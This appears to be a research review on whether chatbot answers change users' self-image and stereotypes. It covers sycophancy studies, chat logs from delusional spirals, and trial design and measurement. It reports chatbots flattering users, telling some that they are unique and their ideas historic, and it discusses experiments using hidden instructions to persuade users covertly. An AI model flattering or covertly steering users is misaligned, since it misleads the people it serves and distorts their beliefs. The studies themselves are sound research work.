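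A survey could find that daily chatbot users are much more likely than other people to think they are unusually original, even if the chatbot has not changed anybody's mind. In an invented example, half of 1,000 people think they are unusually original. Sixty per cent of that half use a chatbot daily, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Of the 450 daily users, 300 (67 per cent) think they are unusually original, compared with 200 (36 per cent) of the other 550 people, a gap of about 30 percentage points. Surveying the same people twice would help to show whether the belief or the habit came first, but a third factor, such as loneliness or a new job, could still have caused both.

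Researchers could instead ask people whether a chatbot has changed how they see themselves. To answer correctly, people would have to remember what they used to think and know what they would think now if they had never used the chatbot. Nobody can observe the latter. An AI companion user interviewed by Eom and Renner (2026) in *Interpersonalized Affordances* had become more confident but could not say "whether that's from the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give" or from working through psychological problems.

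People can also miss changes in their own attitudes. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, writers' attitudes shifted mostly without their noticing. Conversely, people may credit a chatbot with confidence they would have gained anyway. People also tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. If respondents judge chatbots in the same way, a survey on perceived influence would understate the real influence.

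### Who notices bias?

Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed eight women, eight men and nine non-binary or transgender people in 2024. They showed each participant short stories by ChatGPT-3.5 about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" in situations such as buying a car or applying for jobs. The stories about non-binary characters often focused on their gender, even when they were buying a car. One such character saw a car's versatility as "a reflection of their fluid identity".

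Non-binary and transgender participants objected most strongly to these stories. One complained that they were "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". Many of the men and women also thought the stories focused too much on gender, but two of the men saw nothing wrong. Several women were uncomfortable with the stories about women because the characters were emotional or hesitant, while most of the men had no objection. Readers can therefore disagree about whether a story stereotypes people, and the people it describes may be quicker to see the stereotype.

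Of the 25 participants, 23 also described chatbot bias they had seen or heard about before the interview, some only from friends or on Reddit. This figure doesn't estimate how many users notice bias, because Gaba and colleagues recruited largely through university networks and the interviewers asked participants whether ChatGPT was making assumptions about gender. By contrast, none of the 42 students who wrote career plans with a biased assistant reported unusual suggestions, perhaps because they were busy with an essay and nobody had told them to look for any.

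When participants worried about the stories' influence, they were often thinking of other readers. One man thought a younger reader might conclude that life as a non-binary person has to be extremely hard. A non-binary or transgender participant feared that people who aren't trans might come to see trans people as oversensitive. These predictions are plausible, but the interviews did not test whether the stories changed anyone's beliefs, including the participants' own.

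### Feeling affirmed, and feeling less oneself

Eom and Renner recruited 20 users of companion chatbots from Reddit forums in November 2025. These users had talked to their companions for four months to five years, and some said the conversations had strengthened their sense of who they were. One used a companion to put feelings about identity and ethics into words, and came away with sharper views. Another called the companion a more accurate mirror than a therapist, because it was available for hours and the user held nothing back. A few needed their companions less over time. One deleted a therapeutic chatbot after six months of daily use, having learned to analyse social situations alone.

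These accounts show which changes users believe have happened and how users explain those changes. As Eom and Renner acknowledge, such recollections can't establish effects. Forums for AI companions also attract people who like them, so the sample probably contains too few people who tried one, felt worse and left.

Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to deal with partners, friends or relatives. Most thought it had helped them, for example by giving them the courage to speak up. A few had begun to doubt themselves. One teacher felt that she communicated poorly on her own and only seemed skilled with AI's help. She asked, "is that really me?" and wondered whether people would accept her without that help. Another participant worried about losing their uniqueness because everyone else could get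 the same advice.

Although praise may raise someone's opinion of their ability, the teacher's doubt suggests that useful advice may lower it if they give the AI all the credit. Experiments on flattery could miss this effect. The idea still needs testing, because so few people expressed this doubt and there are no measurements over time.

Many of Wan and Hwang's participants preferred AI to their friends for advice because their friends always took their side, whereas AI seemed neutral. Their impression is weak evidence that the advice was neutral, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often failed to notice sycophancy.

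In *Rewriting the Self*, an AI rewrote people's accounts of stressful experiences in the first person. The 28 participants, 27 of them graduate students, thought the new versions were less like their current selves but 0.61 points closer, on a five-point scale, to the person they wanted to be. Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points. Their emotions also became less intense, by 1.39 points on a ten-point scale.

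In *Rewriting the Self*, some participants found the rewritten account encouraging because it sounded like a promise they were making to themselves. For others, it only drew attention to how far they were from the ideal. One said that it was too positive, "making my dark side seem even darker". The study had no comparison group, so participants' emotions might have become less intense with time anyway. Participants also rated how well a text matched them, and a low rating may mean only that their view of themselves had not changed.

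Online complaints are a larger but rougher source. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) searched a Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy and analysed posts and comments from 54,014 users between July and December 2025. Some users had detected flattery by giving the chatbot business ideas they knew were weak, or by comparing its answers with another model's.

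About 0.26 per cent of these users, or roughly 140 people, expressed concern that ChatGPT gives people an inflated view of themselves. This figure doesn't show how common the problem is, because Noshin and colleagues chose posts by keyword and estimated the share with word lists, and because people with an inflated self-image are unlikely to complain about it. One user who raised the concern wrote about other people, whom ChatGPT had supposedly convinced that they were the next genius.

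### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Chat logs don't rely on memory, because they record what the user and the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, apparently the same people whose logs Mehta and colleagues used to look for a feedback loop. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and in four the users believed they had supernatural powers. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. If these beliefs were new, they were extreme changes in what the users believed about their own abilities.

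The researchers drew up 28 categories of message and had a language model sort the messages into them. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or called the conversation itself historic or cosmic, so the share about the user alone may be lower. For example, a chatbot told one person that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". All the percentages are approximate, since the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters on only 78 per cent of a sample.

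Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased something the user had said, extended it, and then told the user they were unique and their ideas had enormous implications. Researchers could hardly try to produce delusions in an experiment, so logs like these are valuable evidence of what chatbots have written in such cases. GPT-4o, now an old model, accounted for 81 per cent of the conversations.

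However, the figure of 37.5 per cent cannot be applied to users in general. Moore and colleagues recruited, partly through a support group, people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. They also left out logs that showed no delusions, so everyone in the sample had delusions.

Researchers cannot tell from the 19 logs how often chatbots ascribe grand significance in conversations that end harmlessly. Chatbots might do so in 37.5 per cent of their messages to anyone who discusses ideas at length, and nearly all of these users might dismiss it. Or chatbots might write this way only in conversations that go badly wrong. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same categories to the logs of similar users who came to no harm. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people have such conversations and how many of those people develop delusions.

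It is also hard to tell cause from effect within the logs. Conversations tended to continue for longer after a chatbot ascribed grand significance to a user, and more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's words may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted those words. Moore and colleagues write that topics like romance "could promote or result from" excessive use.

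### Children and teenagers

Most of the evidence on young people is about how they use chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey conducted in August and September 2026. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), the survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, and 81 per cent of the children who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* instead gives the 81 per cent figure for ages 11 to 17, and 64 per cent for adults. About a third of the children who used chatbots did so daily.

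Among these users, 53 per cent used chatbots for schoolwork and 9 per cent for company or someone to talk to. If 81 per cent of all the children used chatbots, that 9 per cent is about 7 per cent of all the children. The technology news site DIGIT describes another Ofcom report, in which 11 per cent of children in the same age range had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The two figures may differ because of the wording, so they are not good evidence of a trend.

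*Me, myself & AI* (2025), a report by the British charity Internet Matters, found that vulnerable children were especially likely to treat chatbots as companions. It counts children as vulnerable if they receive support for special educational needs or have a health condition that requires professional help. Many of them probably had these difficulties before they used a chatbot. If a survey found lower self-esteem among children with AI companions, those difficulties could explain some or all of the difference.

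Ofcom published a discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), alongside its survey. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, so the way a relationship develops may be harmful even if each reply is acceptable. For instance, a child might keep asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends instead of talking to them. Children of the Digital Age adds that researchers have not yet established how often this happens or what it leads to. It also mentions an earlier study of young people's chats in which the researchers could read what the young people typed but not the replies. From logs like these, researchers can learn what children ask about themselves, but not whether the answers flattered or stereotyped them.

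Children might be easier to influence than adults. DIGIT reports that few of the children in Ofcom's research questioned the accuracy of AI, and the picture-book experiments found that generics can encourage essentialism in children as young as three. But those generics were about an invented people and came from a book, so the results don't show how a ten-year-old would take a chatbot's remark about girls and computers. Teenagers also have less experience than adults to set against a chatbot's opinion of them, so the small changes in self-image that researchers have found in adults may be a poor guide to the effects on teenagers.

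## How should these effects be measured?

Random assignment can show that a chatbot's answers changed a score on a questionnaire, but not that the score measures a stereotype. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a medical example of the same problem. A trial may show that AI-written summaries save doctors time without showing that the summaries preserve the clinical meaning. Likewise, a count of stereotypical jobs in students' essays shows what students wrote, which may differ from what they believe.

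### A measure for each outcome

The easiest beliefs to measure are those about how common a trait is, because researchers can ask for a number, such as how many out of 100 nurses are men, and compare it with real data, such as employment statistics. Asking for a number is also clearer than asking whether people agree that "nurses are women", since one person may agree because they think most nurses are women and another because they think nearly all are.

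To find out how people explain a pattern, researchers can ask what would happen if circumstances changed, as in the questions about the adopted Zarpie and the girl who moves to a school that teaches physics. A good essentialism scale would also measure the belief that a group's members are alike separately from the belief that something inside them makes them alike, because Noyes and Keil found that generics affected the first belief much more.

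In principle, researchers can easily check second-order beliefs by asking the group's members what they think, but the result depends on which members they ask. Lira Luttges and colleagues judged Democrats' guesses about Republicans against the answers of 252 Republicans recruited online for the same study. If Republicans who take online surveys care more about the environment than other Republicans do, Democrats' guesses were less wrong than they seemed.

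When researchers use a feeling thermometer to measure warmth towards another group, it helps to have people rate their own group too. In the same study, warmth towards people's own party fell by about 1 point while warmth towards the other party rose, so participants were not just giving everyone higher ratings. Individual changes also varied considerably around the average. About half of the participants became warmer towards the other party, and most of the others didn't change.

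A choice with real consequences for the participant, such as talking to a real opponent instead of thinking about death, can show whether a warmer rating makes any practical difference. But a yes-or-no choice gives little information about each person, so studies that use one need more participants. Velez and colleagues found a small, statistically significant effect of stealth persuasion on a scale made from three questions. When they reduced one of the questions to support or no support, the estimated effect was 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

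Researchers should check self-ratings against other evidence. If a woman rates herself as more patient after weeks of praise from a chatbot, they could ask her sister to rate her patience, or measure how long the woman persists with an irritating task. The sister may be biased, but randomly assigning users to receive praise or not should spread such biases evenly across the two groups. If self-ratings rise in the praised group but relatives' ratings don't, the users have probably come to overrate themselves.

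A change in an implicit association test score would, on its own, be weak evidence that a chatbot had changed a belief. The test measures reaction times, which may help with the problem of dishonest answers, but a person who has heard all his life that nurses are women may pair the two quickly without believing that women make better nurses. The same person's score can also vary considerably from one sitting to the next, which makes small effects hard to see. The content of the test has to match what people read, which it mostly didn't in Kiritchenko and colleagues' study. Taking the test may also change people's behaviour, as Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment suggested, so it should be given last.

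### Was the change an improvement?

A study that counts every stronger stereotype as harm will sometimes count accurate information as harm. Suppose that 10 per cent of a country's nurses are men and a user guesses 30 per cent. A chatbot gives the correct figure, and the user's next guess is 12 per cent. The user now associates nursing more strongly with women, but is also much closer to the truth. Researchers can avoid the mistake by measuring the change in distance from the true value:

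gain in accuracy = |guess before − true value| − |guess after − true value|

Here the gain is 20 − 2 = 18 points. Another user first guesses 12 per cent, reads that "nurses are women", and then guesses 2 per cent. This user's stereotype has also become stronger, but the guess has become less accurate, so the gain is 2 − 8 = −6 points.

The formula ignores whether people guessed too high or too low, so someone who moves from 5 points too low to 5 points too high scores zero. Researchers should therefore report the direction of the errors too. People who answer more carefully the second time will seem to have gained accuracy, so a study needs a comparison group that answers the same questions twice. Lira Luttges and colleagues had no such group when they measured accuracy, and they advise more caution about that result than about the gains in warmth.

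For self-ratings, a friend's rating or a test score can substitute for the true value, though neither is perfect. Feelings have no true value, so the formula can't show whether a change in warmth is an improvement. People can also give an accurate figure but explain it wrongly, so a study also needs questions about causes.

### What to compare the chatbot with

The right comparison group depends on what researchers want to know.

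| Comparison group | What the difference in results reflects |
|---|---|
| No conversation | The content, the experience of chatting, and any difference in who drops out |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | Mainly what the chatbot wrote about the group |
| The same content in a text by a person | What the chatbot adds to the content |
| The same chatbot without special instructions | What the instructions add to ordinary use |

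Comparing a chat with one on an unrelated topic isolates the effect of content only if the two conversations are otherwise alike. In the third synthetic-contact study, Lira Luttges and colleagues asked the Democrats who talked with the Republican bot to play a neutral policy researcher. They instructed the comparison bot, which talked about pets, to debate and look for points of disagreement. The two groups therefore differed in role and tone as well as topic. The argument about pets probably did not make people colder toward Republicans, because those who played a computer game gave Republicans almost the same ratings. But neither comparison group had to act as a neutral researcher, and playing that role might by itself make a partisan a little fairer.

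*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving every group the same screen layout, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a better design for an effect of AI. It also warns that people in a comparison group may use AI anyway, because it is freely available. This matters more in longer trials, because over several weeks participants in any group can ask another chatbot the same question, which would shrink the difference between groups. Researchers can at least ask participants how often they did this.

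Even a well-matched comparison group doesn't remove demand effects, because participants can guess the purpose of the study from the topic of the conversation. Asking the questions days later, in a separate survey on many subjects, makes the connection less obvious. Velez and colleagues put their weekly question about basic income among questions about other policies. Researchers can also estimate the size of demand effects with Brotzeller's method of varying what participants think the researchers expect.

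### Floors, missing people and subgroups

Many of the Democrats in the synthetic-contact studies rated Republicans at or near zero. If a chatbot made those people more hostile, the thermometer couldn't show it. Such floor effects also make results depend on the method of analysis, which is why the warmth that remained after a week was significant when Lira Luttges and colleagues compared ranks but not when they compared averages. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by testing their questions first, adding some that leave room for movement in both directions, and choosing the analysis before they see the results.

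Losing participants is most harmful when the losses differ between groups. Velez and colleagues paid $10 for the final survey, and 81 per cent of each group answered it. They found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of different groups. In the fifth synthetic-contact study, about 82 per cent of those who had talked with the Republican bot came back a week later, compared with 85 per cent of the others, and people who didn't return were about five years younger on average. Lira Luttges and colleagues gave more weight to participants who resembled the missing ones, which changed the estimated effect only from 1.03 to 1.10 points. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have measured.

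Claims about differences between subgroups, such as liberal and conservative women's responses to lifelike chatbots, need a direct test of the difference. In the fourth synthetic-contact study, the effect on willingness to talk with a real opponent was significant among Republicans but not among Democrats, yet the difference between the parties was not significant (p = 0.27). Similarly, stealth persuasion moved people who trusted the platform by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

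Differences in effect between groups of users are hard to detect because each group's estimate uses only part of the sample. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the variance of the estimate in each half is twice that of the estimate for everyone. The variance of the difference between the halves is the sum of the two, or four times the original. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect, and detecting a difference half as large takes sixteen times as many. A study of whether chatbots affect mainly conservative women, or mainly strong partisans, must be much larger than a study of whether they affect users overall.

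### What did the chatbot write?

A chatbot may not do what researchers tell it to. One with instructions to flatter may stay fairly neutral, and an ordinary one may flatter without instructions. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a way to check. They started with 30 statements about a chatbot's behaviour and had 877 people, in three studies, use such statements to rate chatbots in other people's conversations. They ended up with eight statements, each rated from 1 to 5, which fall into three groups:

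- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supports the user's view and seldom disagrees or questions assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flatters excessively, seems eager to please and tries to win the user's favour.
- Excitement: it seems enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

In the second study, chatbots instructed to flatter scored 4.09 on average, and those instructed to challenge the user scored 2.70. The third study found a smaller gap, 3.94 against 2.92. Both studies found only a small difference in excitement. Raters tended to trust excited chatbots more and obsequious ones less, so a single total score can hide these opposite reactions.

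Rehani and colleagues then had three language models use the scale to rate 838 conversations. The models' scores for the two kinds of chatbot differed by 2.0 to 2.4 points, more than the human raters' scores did. Researchers could therefore score every conversation in a long trial at little cost. But the two kinds of chatbot were at opposite extremes, so the results don't show how well the models would detect smaller differences between ordinary chatbots. Each model rated each conversation only once, and the paper gives two different lists of the model versions used.

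A more basic limit for studies of self-concept is that the scale doesn't test whether agreement is warranted. A chatbot that correctly agrees with a user scores higher for uncritical agreement than one that wrongly objects. The scale can confirm that two chatbots behaved differently, but to show that the praise was undeserved, researchers need another test, such as Naveed and Fain's method of telling a model both sides of the same conflict. Rehani and colleagues also caution that their raters were onlookers and that users may see flattery differently. Onlookers are probably better for checking what a chatbot did, since people often fail to notice flattery aimed at themselves.

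Answers about social groups need a different checklist. Raters or a language model could record whether each answer contains an unquantified generalization (such as "teenagers are impulsive"), a reminder that individuals differ, a figure or a causal explanation.

### How many people does a study need?

The power of a study is its chance of finding a significant effect when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. With two equal groups and the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need

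people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting an effect of 0.36, the size that Velez and colleagues found for one open conversation, takes about 121 people per group. Detecting 0.034, the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion, takes about 13,600. The second effect is less than a tenth as large, and because the formula squares d, it takes more than a hundred times as many people.

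Measuring the same belief at the start can greatly reduce these numbers. Much of the spread in people's final answers comes from differences that were already there, and researchers can subtract the part that the first answers predict. If the first and last answers have a correlation of r, the number needed becomes

people per group ≈ (1 − r²) × 15.7 / d²

The table uses correlations from chatbot experiments. Two come from Lira Luttges and colleagues. The highest comes from people in a voice-chat experiment, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), who did not talk to a model.

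| First measurement | Correlation with the last | People per group for 0.36 | People per group for 0.034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 121 | 13,600 |
| Accuracy of guesses about the other party | 0.46 | 95 | 10,700 |
| Warmth towards the other party | 0.71 | 60 | 6,700 |
| Opinion on an issue | 0.94 | 14 | 1,600 |

These correlations come from single sessions and would probably be weaker over several months, so a baseline measurement helps less when the follow-up is late. In practice, 14 people per group would be far too few, because one or two odd answers could change the result.

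Velez and colleagues measured attitudes to basic income six times before the treatment began. Their estimated effect was 0.034, with a standard error of 0.018. Without the earlier measurements, the standard error would have been roughly 0.04, so these measurements improved precision about as much as recruiting four or five times as many participants would have. But if the true effect was 0.034, the experiment still had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting it. If low exposure halves the intent-to-treat effect, a study needs four times as many participants to have the same chance of detecting it.

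### Can language models replace participants?

Simulated participants, which are language models that answer as if they were particular people, would make such large samples cheap. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether their answers change as people's do in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. In the study, 391 people in the United Kingdom rated a statement on each of three topics: universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. They used a five-point scale, and rated each statement again after reading three Reddit comments on the topic. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's age, education, personality scores and other details.

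All six models failed when they had to guess both a participant's starting view and how it changed. They produced too few strong opinions, and their final ratings differed systematically from people's. They did better when the researchers supplied the real starting views. Five of the six then showed no significant bias, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average bias, 0.01 points, but its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error.

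After reading the comments, people often kept their original ratings, while the models made frequent small changes. When people did change their ratings, they tended to move them further than the models did. The models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to people's rankings.

The wording of a statement affected some models' simulated responses more than it affected people's. Half of the participants rated a statement in favour of basic income, and the other half rated one against it. People's support fell by about the same amount with the favourable statement (0.43 points) as with the unfavourable one (0.36). Among Gemini's simulated participants, it fell by 0.54 points with the favourable statement and by only 0.05 with the unfavourable one. A researcher who tested only the simulated participants might have reported a wording effect that people didn't show.

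None of these participants talked with a chatbot, and none of the topics was a stereotype. But there is little reason to expect simulations to do better on stereotypes, because models exaggerate the differences between social groups. Future models may do better, but among these six models, the newer and more capable ones were not consistently more accurate.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites research in which models forecast the effects found in large collections of social-science experiments. But *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious weakness in such forecasts. In a replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but they also found significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been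 significant in people. Simulated participants could therefore easily turn a null result, such as the weekly results in the stealth experiment, into a false positive.

Simulations are more useful for improving a study before people take part. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UnexpectedParrots*, had 50 simulated participants work through a draft survey and examined the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. For a question about how often people had come across AI-generated content, the reasoning showed that answers would depend partly on how good people thought they were at recognising it. Simulated participants can expose such problems even if they aren't realistic. The question "How many nurses are caring?" is similarly ambiguous, because "caring" can describe a nurse's character or job.

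Hullman and colleagues also describe a compromise, statistical calibration. Researchers collect answers from some real people, measure how far the model's predictions are from those answers, and use the errors to correct a larger set of simulated answers. This can reduce the number of people a study needs, but not by much when the model predicts badly. Simulated participants can therefore replace some early piloting and help researchers choose between designs, but the final test of whether a chatbot changes a stereotype, by how much and for how long still needs real people.

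### A trial of four kinds of answer

A direct test would give participants access to a chatbot for twelve weeks, on a platform like the one Velez and colleagues built, with hidden instructions that change only what it writes about social groups. One group's chatbot would use generics, another's individuation hedges, another's percentages and another's structural explanations. A fifth group would use the same chatbot without special instructions. All the statements would be true, and the answers would be about the same length, because longer answers tend to persuade more.

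Few people would ask about the chosen groups without encouragement, so each week participants would be paid to do one task that leads them to ask about a group, such as helping a fictional niece choose her school subjects. They would use the chatbot as they liked for the rest of the week. The platform would log every answer about a group, and raters would check whether a sample of these answers had the intended form. Researchers would use the tasks to measure how an answer affects the person who reads it, and the free conversations to measure how often such answers come up.

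The computer could also choose half of the social groups at random for each participant and apply the special instructions only to those. Researchers could then compare a person's beliefs about nurses and engineers, for example, when the instructions covered only one of them. However, someone who reads several structural explanations may start to look for circumstances behind other patterns too, and only a comparison with the fifth group would show that effect.

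Before the trial, participants would estimate how common various traits are, explain some group differences, rate their warmth towards the groups and describe themselves. They would answer a few of these questions each week, mixed with unrelated ones, and all of them again at the end of the trial and three and six months later. Some would also make a costly choice, such as whether to give part of their payment to a charity that supports one of the groups. Women would rate their own technical ability, and a friend of each woman would rate it too. The researchers should set aside money for the late surveys at the start, so that they don't cancel them if the first results are small, as Velez and colleagues did.

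To reliably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs 1,570 people per group, according to the formula. Comparing four versions with the ordinary chatbot requires a stricter significance level, which raises the number to about 2,230. Adjusting for baseline answers that have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones lowers it to about 1,140. If 81 per cent of participants answer the final survey, each group has to start with about 1,400 people, or 7,000 across the five groups. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants, so getting 7,000 at the same rate would take about 11 million invitations. By six months more people would have dropped out, so the trial could reliably detect only larger effects.

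### Consent and debriefing

In this trial, researchers would deliberately expose some participants to stereotypes. They could limit the harm by recruiting only adults, using only statements that data support and that ordinary chatbots already make, and excluding claims that a group is dangerous or inferior. Researchers would then learn little about the effects of a hateful chatbot, but that seems acceptable.

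The trial could also harm people outside it. A participant who reads that women prefer other fields might discourage his daughter, who never agreed to take part, from studying engineering. An independent monitor could follow the weekly answers and stop any version that lowered warmth towards a group by more than a preset limit.

Consent is difficult because a full explanation would give away the purpose. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information, but not on which topic. Researchers could similarly tell participants that the chatbot may describe groups of people in different ways. This might make participants more watchful, though equally so in every experimental group. Twelve weeks of conversations would also contain private details about participants and their families, so the researchers should keep the passages about social groups and delete the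 rest as soon as possible.

Researchers usually debrief participants at the end of a study, explaining its purpose and correcting any false impressions. Pohl and colleagues waited until they had collected their data before telling participants that the comments came from Reddit and might contain false information. That delay was short, but waiting until the end of a six-month follow-up would leave people with a one-sided picture for half a year. Researchers could instead debrief a random half of each group after twelve weeks and the other half after the last survey. This would leave fewer people for measuring how long the effects last, but it would test whether debriefing works.

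The debriefing should supply whatever each version left out, including the figures, the likely causes and the variation within the group. If people who read generics and were debriefed early still differ from users of the ordinary chatbot six months later, the researchers should give them a better correction.
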